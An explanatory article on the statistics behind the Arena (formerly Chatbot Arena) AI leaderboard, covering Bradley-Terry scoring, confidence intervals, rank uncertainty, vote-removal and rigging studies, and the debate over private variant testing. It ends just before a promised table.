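# Noise, selection and style effects in AI leaderboards built on pairwise votes

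## How does Arena turn votes into a score?

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by its visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads two answers without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the better one. A statistical fit turns the votes into a score for each model. The leaderboard ranks models by this score, and AI companies cite their places on it. The score estimates how often visitors prefer one model's answers to another's. This is a narrower measure than AI progress, although the leaderboard can look like a history of that progress because it goes back to the spring of 2023. A model's score can change by chance, or because different people vote or the calculation changes, even if the model stays the same.

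The site began as a PhD research project at the University of California, Berkeley, run by LMSYS, a research collective that had also built an open chatbot called Vicuna. LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (May 2023), ranked nine models on about 4,700 votes from a single week, with Vicuna in first place. The project moved to its own website in September 2024 because it wanted more independence, according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). In April 2025 the team formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which traded as LMArena, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. LMArena shortened its name to Arena on 28 January 2026.

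The company makes its money by selling evaluations, and Arena's *FAQ* lists model labs among the customers, so part of its income comes from the firms it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put the service's annualised revenue at $100 million in June 2026. In October, investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

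When it was renamed, Arena reported more than five million monthly users in 150 countries and 60 million conversations a month. Not every conversation ends in a vote, and Arena keeps separate leaderboards for text, images, video, web pages and other kinds of output. The Text leaderboard, the direct successor to the 2023 list, had 5,781,909 votes on 339 models on 11 April 2026, according to *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026) by MessengerBot, a chatbot vendor that took the figures from the live page.

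### One battle, from prompt to vote

Arena's help page *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, last updated in November 2026, describes how voting works. A visitor enters any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote immediately or first send follow-up prompts to the same two models. The vote can go to either answer, "tie" or "both are bad". These four options go back to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper in which the organisers set out their method. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. One such comparison is called a battle, and a vote for one of the two answers is called a decisive vote.

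Arena lets visitors choose two named models to compare side by side, but its rankings exclude votes cast with the names visible. A model can reveal its identity in its answer, so Chiang and colleagues used keywords to discard conversations that contained names such as "GPT" or "Anthropic". Some of the models are unreleased and appear under code names. Arena's current policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least one publicly available model in every battle and two in at least a fifth of battles.

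Users can continue the conversation after voting. The site then draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. After a vote of "tie" or "both are bad", it gives each new model the earlier answer from the same side of the screen. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, reports that about 70% of votes were the first in their session and that the longest session had 118 votes.

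Arena now also collects votes from people who did not ask for a battle. Since March 2026 it has turned a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and on 12 May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it began counting the votes. Users can skip the choice, but Arena discards skips, so every counted vote from these battles favors one model.

### Why the organisers gave up Elo

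LMSYS first scored the models with Elo ratings, the method chess has used for more than 60 years. Give model A the rating *a* and model B the rating *b*. The expected result for A, between 0 and 1, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

After the battle, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and B's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. K sets the size of the change. Arena's early code used K = 4 and started every model at 1000. A model 200 points ahead of its opponent has an expected result of 0.76, so with K = 4 it gains about one point after a win and drops about three after a loss.

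But the ratings depend on the order of the battles. Suppose two models, A and B, start level and meet 200 times, and each wins 100. If A wins the first 100 and B the last 100, A ends about 160 points behind B. Reversing the order puts A about 160 points ahead. Real votes arrive well mixed, which makes the effect much smaller but doesn't eliminate it. The tutorial *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces a demonstration from the Arena team in which processing the same battles in reverse order gave substantially different ratings. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking Unraveled*, also identify inconsistent rankings as a problem with applying Elo to language models.

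In chess, this weighting of recent games is deliberate because players improve and decline. LMSYS argued in *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (December 2023) that Arena does not need a method that updates one game at a time, because most language models do not change after release and the organisers have the complete record of battles. LMSYS had already tried shuffling the battles 1,000 times, computing Elo each time and combining the results, which gave stable scores but made the confidence intervals too wide. It replaced this method with a Bradley-Terry fit, which uses all battles at once and ignores their order.

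The switch gave up one advantage of online Elo-type scores. As Arena later explained in a technical post, these scores never converge, but they adapt when conditions change. A fit to the whole record converges on a single answer, if one exists.

### The Bradley-Terry fit

Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. Each AI model gets a single strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

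P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

which is the same as saying that the log-odds of a win for A, the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, equal *a* − *b*. Apart from the units, this is the Elo formula. What changed in 2023 was the way of finding the numbers.

The organisers find the strengths by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each battle becomes one row of a table, with +1 in the column of one contestant, −1 in the column of the other and 0 everywhere else; the outcome is 1 or 0. The coefficients of the regression are the strengths. For any trial set of strengths, the formula gives the winner of each battle a probability *p* of winning, and the battle adds −log *p* to a total penalty. That penalty is 0.11 if the winner's probability was 90% and 2.30 if it was 10%. The computer adjusts all the strengths together until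 the total is as small as possible. Because the total is a sum, the order of the battles does not affect the result.

LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss, which pulls scores together. If A wins 50 of 100 battles against B, ties 30 and loses 20, its share is 65% and it leads by about 108 points. With ties left out, it would lead by about 159. The fit uses only differences between models, so it can't record that both answers were poor when a visitor votes "both are bad". Visitors could become less happy with every model on the site without any score falling.

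The fit also ranks models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B in 64% of battles and B beats C in 64%, the two score differences add up, and the formula gives A a 76% chance of beating C. Arena can therefore rank hundreds of models with a few million votes.

To get from strengths to the familiar four-digit numbers, one multiplies by 400/ln 10, or about 174 points per unit of log-odds, and adds a constant, as Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* derives. (Arena's technical post gives the rule as "times 400, plus 1000". That is exact only for logarithms to base 10; applied to natural logarithms it would stretch every gap by a factor of 2.3.) The result is the Arena score, and it has a direct reading:

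| Gap in points | Log-odds | Odds of a win | Expected win rate of the higher-scored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% |
| 40 | 0.23 | 1.26 to 1 | 55.7% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

The win rates count a tie as half a win. A model that trails by 40 points still has an expected win rate of about 44%. On the first leaderboard, Vicuna led the last-placed StableLM by 311 points, for an expected win rate of 86%. These figures measure visitors' preferences, not how much more one model can do than another. A lead of 400 points means that visitors prefer the higher-scored model's answers ten to one, and they may do so because the answers are correct, friendlier or better laid out.

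### Where the zero point comes from

The votes determine only the differences between scores, so adding 500 points to every score leaves every predicted win rate the same, and someone has to choose a reference point. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the statistics, gives two usual ways to do this, which are to make all strengths sum to zero or to fix one of them. Under Elo, the starting value set the average because every point one model gained was lost by another, so the nine ratings of May 2023 average almost exactly 1000. Chiang and colleagues set the strength of the first model in their list to zero. In its 2025 data analysis, LMArena held one open model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 1114 each time it recalculated the scores.

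The anchor is the model or rule that fixes the scale, and scores computed with different anchors can't be compared directly. In the example output of *Arena-Rank*, the LMArena software package that now computes the leaderboards, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1124 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 1061. This doesn't mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro was ten points above Mixtral, because the package uses a different zero point by default. The 63-point gap between the two Gemini models is the same under any anchor and gives Gemini 2.5 Pro an expected win rate of 59% against Flash. Which model is the first to pass 1,500, however, depends partly on the anchor.

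### Correcting for uneven pairings

Arena has not drawn all pairs equally often. In Arena's first week, LMSYS matched models it expected to be close, then switched to uniform draws. Later it concentrated votes on closely matched pairs, where each extra vote reduces uncertainty more. New models also start with no battles.

Chiang and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each battle's penalty by the probability with which the system drew that pair. If the site shows A against B four times as often as A against C, each A–B battle counts a quarter as much as each A–C battle. The fit then estimates the scores that would have resulted if every pair had been equally likely. The weights matter because the Bradley-Terry formula only approximately describes how visitors vote. If it were exact, the weights would hardly matter, since any mix of pairings would lead to the same strengths. Because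 it is approximate, no single set of strengths fits every pair exactly, and the weights determine how much each pair influences the result.

Arena now uses a simpler policy. It draws public models with roughly equal probability, with some adjustments, and still reweights. LMArena published the open-source package Arena-Rank to replace an older repository it had stopped maintaining. The package reweights in favour of models with fewer battles and can add terms to the formula. Arena uses these terms for style control (a correction for length and formatting) and, since May 2026, to correct for two biases it found in the battles inserted into ordinary chats.

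Arena promises on its policy page that scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling probabilities. That is true in a limited sense. Weighting can give votes on a rare pairing more influence, but many pairings have no votes to weight because Arena retires old models before new ones arrive. For those pairs, the score gap is inferred through comparisons with other models. The weights also don't affect who votes or what they ask.

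### What the fit takes for granted

The scores depend on the battles being a representative sample of the people who come to Arena and the prompts they choose to type, which may not resemble the work a reader has in mind. The standard theory, as Fang and colleagues describe it, also assumes that the outcomes are independent of one another. The roughly 30% of votes that came later in a session fit that assumption poorly, because the same person is usually still on the same topic, with an earlier answer in the context. A hundred of these votes therefore carry less information than a hundred votes from unrelated people.

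The formula also gives each model a single strength, whatever the opponent, the prompt or the date. With 339 models there are 57,291 possible pairs, and the fit describes them all with 338 free numbers, so it cannot capture some patterns. If visitors preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 60 to 40, the fit would give all three the same strength and predict 50% for each pair. Fang and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to make the same point. A more practical worry is that models can change over time. A frozen model, such as a dated snapshot or a set of published weights, keeps its behaviour, but a model that a company hosts may change. The blogger Clayton lists hidden instructions, numerical compression and the way the system picks its words among the things a company can alter without changing the model's name.

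LMSYS ran into this when it adopted the fit and stopped pooling the votes for the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that corresponds to a 57% win rate for the March version. LMSYS saw three possible explanations. Visitors might really prefer the older version, the voters or their prompts might have changed around July, or the comparison might be unfair because LMSYS had retired the March version before newer models arrived, so the two had faced different opponents. The scores alone could not show which explanation was right, so LMSYS put the March version back online. After about 1,000 new votes, it was still doing well.

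The third explanation concerns the last requirement, that the comparisons connect all the models under stable conditions. If no chain of battles linked two groups of models, no fit could place them on one scale. Even when all the models are connected, by a 1957 theorem that Fang and colleagues restate, the fit has a unique finite answer only if every way of dividing the models into two groups leaves each group with at least one win over the other. A model that had won all its battles would get an infinite score, but this is very unlikely now that Arena collects at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model.

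Weak links between models are a more realistic problem. Suppose voters compared A with B in 2024 and B with C in 2025, after A had been retired. The estimated gap between A and C then depends entirely on their results against B. If the 2025 prompts suit B less well than the 2024 prompts did, say by 30 points, C's lead over A will be 30 points too large, and more votes of the same kind will not correct it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study by researchers at Cohere Labs and several universities, found that Arena had withdrawn many models without notifying their makers and that the withdrawals made the rankings less reliable. Arena now publishes a list of the models it has retired from battles, which lets outsiders see where the links are weak but does not strengthen them.

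## How much do scores and ranks move by chance?

Extra votes reduce sampling error, the part of a score that would change with a different set of visitors and prompts, but they cannot fix a weak link between models. The size of the sampling error depends mainly on the number of votes, and simple arithmetic is enough to estimate it. For a model with a few thousand votes, it is several points, about as large as the gaps between neighbouring models near the top of the leaderboard.

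### The standard error of one score

Suppose a model faces only opponents of equal strength whose scores are known exactly, and no vote is a tie. Each vote is then like a fair coin toss. After *n* votes, the model's share of wins has a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and its value with unlimited votes) of 0.5/√*n*, which is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 votes.

The next step turns the share of wins into log-odds, the unit of the Bradley-Terry fit. A small change in a share *p* changes the log-odds by 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) times as much. At *p* = 0.5 this factor is 4, so the standard error in log-odds is 4 × 0.5/√*n*, or 2/√*n*. One unit of log-odds is worth about 174 points, which gives

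standard error of a score ≈ 347/√*n* points

About 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the value they estimate. The table gives the resulting 95% intervals for a single score and for the gap between two models with the same number of votes.

| Votes per model | Standard error of the score | 95% interval for the score | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | ±21.5 | ±30.5 |
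| 3,000 | 6.3 | ±12.4 | ±17.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | ±6.8 | ±9.6 |
| 50,000 | 1.6 | ±3.0 | ±4.3 |

Halving the error in a model's score takes four times as many votes. At 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on the leaderboard, a model's true score could easily be 20 points above or below its listed score.

Real opponents are stronger or weaker than the model, and a vote from a lopsided battle adds less information about the model's score. Each vote adds *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of winning. A vote from an even match adds 0.25, and a vote against an opponent 400 points weaker adds 0.083, so three of the latter are worth about one of the former. The standard error is 174 points divided by the square root of the total over all votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) uses the same total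 as a quick measure of uncertainty.

### The gap between two models

If two scores have independent errors and equal standard errors, the gap between them has a standard error 1.41 times that of either score, because the variances add. Two equally strong models with 1,000 votes each would be at least ten points apart about half the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* objected that identical copies of a model had received different scores. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores lay within a reasonable confidence interval.

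Rearranged, the formula gives about 2 × (681/*g*)² as the number of votes each model needs for the 95% interval around a gap of *g* points to exclude zero. That is 2,300 votes for a gap of 20 points, 9,300 for ten points and 37,000 for five. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was first on Arena with 1,527 points, seven ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. Establishing a gap of seven points takes about 19,000 votes for each model. The models in places 5 to 15 were all within 14 points of each other.

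### How Arena calculates its intervals

Until July 2025 the organisers estimated sampling error with the bootstrap. This method draws battles at random from the real record, putting each one back before drawing the next, until it has a new record of the same size. Some battles appear in the new record more than once and others not at all. It then fits all the scores again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of a model's scores form its interval. The method needs no formula, but with millions of battles it takes a lot of computing.

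On 23 July 2025 Arena switched to a closed-form formula, meaning one that gives the interval directly from a single fit. It uses a standard result about estimates that minimise a sum of penalties, as the Bradley-Terry fit does. Near its lowest point the total penalty is shaped like a bowl. The lowest point moves little when the data change if the bowl is steep, and it moves more if individual battles pull in very different directions. For a single score the variance (the square of the standard error) is therefore roughly

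V / H²

where H measures the steepness of the bowl and V the variability of the pulls. In the coin-toss case above, H and V are both *n*/4, and the variance is 4/*n*, the same result as before. Arena compared the two methods and found that the intervals closely matched. LMArena built the formula into the Arena-Rank package, which runs more than 30 times as fast as the code it replaced.

The intervals nevertheless became wider that month, because Arena also revised the weights that favour rare pairings. Suppose a model has 900 battles against one common opponent and 100 against a rare one, and the fit gives both pairings equal influence by counting each rare battle nine times. This also multiplies the random variation in each rare vote by nine. With weights *w*, the fit is only as precise as an unweighted fit with (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*² votes. Here that is 360 votes instead of 1,000, and the standard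 error rises from 11 to 18 points. Arena accepted the wider intervals in order to represent all models equally, and it warned that more models would tie, especially on leaderboards with few votes per model.

The simple formula gives intervals close to those Arena publishes. The next table compares the two for four models on a Text leaderboard from late 2026, first with all votes (Arena's default view) and then with only the decisive votes (a separate view). The formula's intervals are at the 95% level, which LMArena uses in the example code for its package.

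| All votes | Formula | Arena | Decisive votes | Formula | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,273 | ±10.4 | ±10 | 3,309 | ±11.8 | ±13 |
| 20,779 | ±4.7 | ±5 | 15,792 | ±5.4 | ±7 |
| 45,469 | ±3.2 | ±4 | 34,368 | ±3.7 | ±5 |
| 84,375 | ±2.3 | ±3 | 64,350 | ±2.7 | ±4 |

With decisive votes only, Arena's intervals are 10% to 50% wider than the formula's. The weights are probably the main reason, though unequal opponents and uncertainty in the opponents' scores also contribute. With all votes, the two appear to match more closely than they really do. Nearly a quarter of these votes were ties, which count as half a win and therefore vary less than wins and losses. The ties should make the intervals about 12% narrower than the formula suggests, but Arena's intervals are no narrower.

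Leaving out the ties doesn't make the ranking much less precise. The top model's interval grows from ±10 to ±13, but the gaps between models grow too. For example, the top model's lead over a cheaper Google model rises from 29 to 36 points.

These intervals cover only sampling error. They would be too narrow if votes varied more than the Bradley-Terry model assumes, for instance because many came from the same visitors. Adding votes can also change the mix of prompts. When Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats in May 2026, it expected narrower intervals and steadier ranks, but the new votes also brought longer and harder prompts. Such a change can move a score even if sampling error is close to zero.

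### What the rank spread shows

Arena lists two kinds of rank. The raw rank is simply a model's place in the order of scores. The rank spread gives the best and worst places that the confidence intervals allow:

- The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval.
- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the lower end of this model's interval.

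The best rank describes a very lucky case in which the model's true score is at the top of its interval and every other model's is at the bottom. For the worst rank, everything goes the other way. An invented leaderboard with five models shows how this works:

| Model | Score | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 ± 10 | 1490–1510 | 1 | 1–3 |
| B | 1496 ± 4 | 1492–1500 | 2 | 1–3 |
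| C | 1489 ± 5 | 1484–1494 | 3 | 1–4 |
| D | 1484 ± 4 | 1480–1488 | 4 | 3–4 |
| E | 1470 ± 6 | 1464–1476 | 5 | 5–5 |

Model C is third, but it could be first because no model's interval lies wholly above its own. Model D can't be higher than third because the intervals of A and B both lie wholly above its own. Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. A and D count as tied because both their spreads include third place, even though A's interval lies wholly above D's.

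On the real leaderboard, rank spreads widen quickly below the top. In the late-2026 list, both leading models had a spread of 1–3, while the model in 20th place had a spread of 11–32. Ranks are even less certain in smaller categories. In one Arena category, the leader had only 605 votes and a score interval of ±25. It led the second model by 19 points, yet both had a spread of 1–3, and the model in eighth place could have been anywhere from 3rd to 30th.

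For a single pair of models, requiring that their intervals not overlap is stricter than necessary. If both have intervals of ±5, their scores must differ by more than ten points before the intervals separate, but a gap of just over seven points would be significant at the 5% level. If the two models were equal, their intervals would separate by chance only 0.6% of the time. This extra strictness disappears when many models are close together. Among 20 equally strong models with equal numbers of votes, the intervals of the highest and lowest scorers would separate in more than a third of leaderboards.

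### Is the top model really the best?

An interval of ±5 applies to a model chosen before anyone looked at the votes. The leader is chosen for its high score, which is partly due to luck in which visitors voted. If ten models are equally strong and their errors are independent, a 95% interval misses any given model's true score in 5% of leaderboards, but it misses the top-ranked model's true score in about 22%, nearly always because the measured score is too high. The interval also doesn't give the chance that the leader is the best model, because that also depends on how many others are close behind and how uncertain their scores are.

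Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect on tests that score models by accuracy, which have no voters but do use a limited sample of tasks. They repeatedly drew new sets of tasks from the existing ones and ranked the models each time. On SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 software tasks, two of 173 models shared first place with 79.2%. These two came first in only 30.5% and 29.0% of the redrawn rankings, and the next model came first in 26.4%. The researchers estimated that luck had added 0.9 percentage points to the leading score. By comparison, the top score on this test rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Some of the apparent progress in a series of top scores can therefore be luck, and the same could be true of Arena's top scores.

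The paper tested its correction by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half, ranking the models on one half and scoring them again on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73.

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examines how often the top-ranked model is truly the best. The study simulated six tasks with data matched to version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, another ranking by accuracy. Because the data were simulated, the best model across the whole population of prompts was known. When the prompts were redrawn, that model ranked first only 0% to 58% of the time, depending on the task.

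The paper compares that range with the 95% level of ordinary confidence intervals. The comparison is a little unfair, because an interval for one model's score isn't meant to identify the best model. The range also counts a winner as a failure if it is only a hundredth of a point worse than the best model, a difference that hardly matters to somebody choosing a model. But anyone who announces a new number one is claiming that it is the best model, and in these simulations that claim was often false.

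The paper proposes reporting a set of plausible winners instead of a single winner. The method scores all models on each redrawn set of prompts and compares each model with the best of the rest. It excludes a model only if the evidence against it is strong enough after allowing for all the comparisons made at once. The sets contained the true best model at least 95% of the time, but many were large, with 8 to 35 models. In the same paper's simulated Arena study, the winner was similarly unstable when the ranking came from pairwise votes. The range of 0% to 58% comes from the accuracy tests and can't be assumed to hold for Arena.

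*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) gives a related method for whole rankings. It computes an interval for the gap between every pair of models, with the intervals wide enough that all of them are very likely to contain the true gaps. One model counts as better than another only if the entire interval for their gap is above zero, and these comparisons determine each model's range of possible ranks. If every interval contains the true gap, every range contains the model's true rank.

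This guarantee requires larger gaps between scores. Ten models form 45 pairs. The crudest way to keep the chance of any false verdict at 5% is to divide the 5% by 45, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 3.26. With 10,000 votes per model, a gap must then be at least 16 points to be convincing, instead of 9.6. Few models at the top of Arena's list lead the next model by that much.

### Removing the two votes that matter most

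Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, tested how few votes they could remove and still change the winner. They used 57,477 votes published by Arena's organisers. GPT-4-0125-preview, an OpenAI model from January 2024, ranked first, and OpenAI's GPT-4-1106-preview ranked second. Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the data, swapped these two models. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

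Trying every possible pair of votes would take far too long, so the authors estimated how much each vote influenced the gap between two models. They then removed the most influential votes and fitted all the scores again. This refitting confirmed every reversal they report, although in some cases an even smaller set of votes might be enough to cause one. The two decisive votes were both surprising losses for GPT-4-1106-preview, one to Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and one to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th.

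Upsets have the most influence because a vote moves the score in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected result. For a model with 5,000 votes from fairly even matches, removing a loss that had a 5% chance of happening raises the score by about 0.13 points. Removing two such losses raises it by about a quarter of a point, while the standard error at 5,000 votes is 4.9 points. If two votes can reverse the order of two models, the lead was a small fraction of the sampling error, and anyone who checked the confidence intervals would already have considered the models tied.

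But Huang and colleagues found similar weaknesses in rankings based on bootstrap intervals. In some cases, removing a few votes was enough to make a sole leader share first place. On other leaderboards, more votes had to be removed to change first place: 28 of 29,845 (0.09%) on one for questions about images, and 92 of 3,355 (2.7%) on MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 prepared questions. Huang and colleagues attribute MT-bench's stability to the experts and the questions. MT-bench also had only six models, which leaves more room for a clear winner. By contrast, removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games was enough to change the top team in a basketball ranking.

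Collecting more votes reduces random error but gives much less protection against selection. Suppose a model has 10,000 votes from even matches and 100 of them are removed. If the 100 are chosen at random, wins and losses mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.3 points. If all 100 are losses, the score rises by about 3.5 points. The effect of removing 1% of the votes at random shrinks as votes accumulate, but removing 1% that are all losses raises the score by about 3.5 points whether the model has 10,000 votes or a million.

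In May 2026, Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the analysis to adding and reversing votes. On the same 57,477 votes, they changed first place with five removals, nine additions or three reversals. Reversals are the most efficient because each one takes a win from one model and gives it to the other. Huang and colleagues had needed only two removals, and on a leaderboard for web development they needed 18, compared with 179 for Oyarhoseini and colleagues. These numbers are best read as upper limits, since neither search is sure to find the smallest set.

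A stricter test required the lower-ranked model to overtake the other so clearly that their intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average. At the boundary between 22nd and 23rd place on the Arena data, for example, the number of removals rose from 2 to 19, which is still only 0.03% of the votes. By contrast, thirty random changes barely changed the overall order.

Removing a whole model changed the ranking more. Deleting the most influential model and all its battles, which made up 6.2% of the data, changed the ranks of 28 of the remaining models. One moved ten places, and five of the top ten places went to different models.

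Careless voters add another kind of error. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which random votes replaced 10% of the real ones and moved two models by up to five places. Random votes also pull scores closer together. If a tenth of visitors voted at random, a true gap of 100 points would look like 90, and collecting more votes from the same mix of visitors would not correct this.

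Some people may also rig votes deliberately. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top ranks. Hiding the models' names from voters gives less protection than it seems to, because software can often recognise which model wrote an answer. Four researchers who co-wrote *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reported this weakness to the Arena team in August 2024. The team then worked with them on measuring the risk and on defences such as logins, vote limits and detection of suspicious voters. Since 17 September 2025 Arena has discarded votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. Min and colleagues tested similar defences and found it hard to stop rigging completely, partly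 because a stricter filter also discards more honest votes.

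## How much can private testing raise a score?

A company can also improve its place on Arena without manipulating votes. Arena lets it test several private variants of a model, which are unreleased versions under code names, and release the one that scores best. The company learns which variant visitors like most, but the highest-scoring variant has probably also been lucky in its votes. In spring 2025 critics put the gain from this practice at up to 100 points and LMArena replied that it was about 11, but the two sides were mostly measuring different things.

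The argument mattered beyond the site. Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, wrote at the time that people were using Arena's scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

### Counting the private variants

Arena removes battles with private variants from the data it publishes, so *The Leaderboard Illusion* looked for these variants on the site itself. The study already had records of about two million battles and leaderboard snapshots covering 243 public models. Between January and March 2025, a script that visited the site like an ordinary user added 5,864 battles, about 150 a day. The script asked both models who they were, followed up with an easy question such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Arena discards such conversations, so these votes did not affect the scores.

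The script found 27 text variants whose responses named Meta as their maker, 10 that named Google and 7 that named Amazon. Meta had another 16 variants on the image leaderboard. These counts date from shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models in April. The script found no private variants from academic labs.

Some of these attributions have little evidence behind them. A variant called "kronus" gave 73 answers that pointed to Meta, but two of the 27 gave only one each. The count could also be too low, because the researchers could not identify the makers of 14 further variants and had only three months of data. They suspect that the practice began before that period. In November 2024 a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. The researchers thought this unlikely unless Google was testing several variants at once. That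 is a reasonable guess, although a company can have two good models ready in the same week without picking them by their Arena scores.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. In their slides for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, Singh, Nan and colleagues write that they learned of private testing through their own submissions.

### Two simulations and two live tests

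The researchers did not have the scores of other companies' private variants, so they simulated the gain. They varied the strengths of a family of variants at random around an average of 1200 points, simulated their battles and recorded the highest score. The preprint reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in its summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and appendix. These figures can't both come from the same simulation, because adding variants never lowers the expected best score. The abstract of the NeurIPS version gives no figure.

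Gains of 100 and 50 points are both possible, depending on how much variation one assumes between variants. Testing 10 variants produces a gain of 100 points if the standard deviation of their scores is about 65 points, and testing 20 produces a gain of 50 if it is about 27. The appendix supports the smaller gain, but neither was measured on Arena.

A second simulation compared two companies. The first company's models were weaker on average, but it tested many variants and published the best. The second submitted a single model. The first company ranked higher on the leaderboard.

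The researchers also tried private testing on the real site in March 2025, using two of Cohere's models that can read images. They submitted the same version of the smaller model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena. They submitted two different versions of the larger one, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had reached the final round of Cohere's internal selection.

| Test | Higher score | Lower score | Models ranked in between |
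|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B, identical copies | 1069 (+19/−23) | 1052 (+21/−22) | 4 |
| Aya-Vision-32B, two versions | 1097 (+29/−25) | 1059 (+18/−23) | 9 |

The 17-point gap between the identical copies must be due to chance. With intervals this wide, two identical models will score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. A company that submits two copies and keeps the better score gains about six points on average.

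The 38-point gap between the two larger models is harder to explain by chance. Their intervals overlap slightly, but the 95% interval for the gap itself runs from about 4 to 72 points, so visitors probably did prefer one version to the other, though the size of the difference is very uncertain. The preprint also describes the two scores as the "extreme ends" of those the models obtained. If the researchers chose them for that reason, the gap is somewhat inflated.

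### LMArena's reply

LMArena rejected most of the criticism in its published response. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, that any company could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that large labs tested more models because they developed more. It also said that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. But LMArena promised to state explicitly in a future version of the policy that companies may test multiple variants. The earlier version was evidently unclear on this, and a smaller lab could have read it without realising that it was allowed to enter ten variants at once.

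LMArena objected that the 100-point gain came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, describes a simulation that started from real Arena data and used identical variants. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, the best score was around 11 points too high. LMArena added that this error shrinks towards zero as new visitors vote on the model after its release.

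The note also distinguishes the differences there can be between variants' true scores from the sampling error in their measured scores. Only the sampling error makes the published score wrong. LMArena saw nothing wrong with a company using Arena to find its best variant, since a good test should help people do that.

LMArena was right that the scores of the identical copies differed by no more than the expected error. But the critics were arguing that a company allowed to choose between two such scores will choose the higher one. LMArena also complained that the critics had left out the intervals it had supplied, and the revised preprint includes them.

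### Separating the better variant from the luckier one

A short calculation shows how much of the gain belongs to each side of the argument. Write a variant's measured score as

measured score = family average + real difference + sampling error

Let *d* be the standard deviation of the real differences between variants and *e* the standard error of each score. If the two are independent, the measured scores vary around the family average with a standard deviation of √(*d*² + *e*²). Assume also that both follow a normal distribution. The best of *N* scores then exceeds the average by

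expected gain = *c* × √(*d*² + *e*²)

Here *c* is the average maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. It grows slowly because a new variant raises the maximum only if it beats every earlier one.

The winner is above average partly because it is better and partly because it was lucky. On average, the two parts divide the gain in proportion to their variances:

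- real part = expected gain × *d*²/(*d*² + *e*²)
- error part = expected gain × *e*²/(*d*² + *e*²)

If a lab tests 27 variants, as Meta did, and each receives 3,000 votes, the formula in the previous section gives a standard error of 6.3 points. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, their measured scores have a standard deviation of 16.3 points, and the best measured score is about 33 points above the family average. Real differences make up 85% of the variance, so about 28 of these points are real and about 5 are error.

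The assumed 15 points matter a great deal, as the next table shows. All figures are in Arena points.

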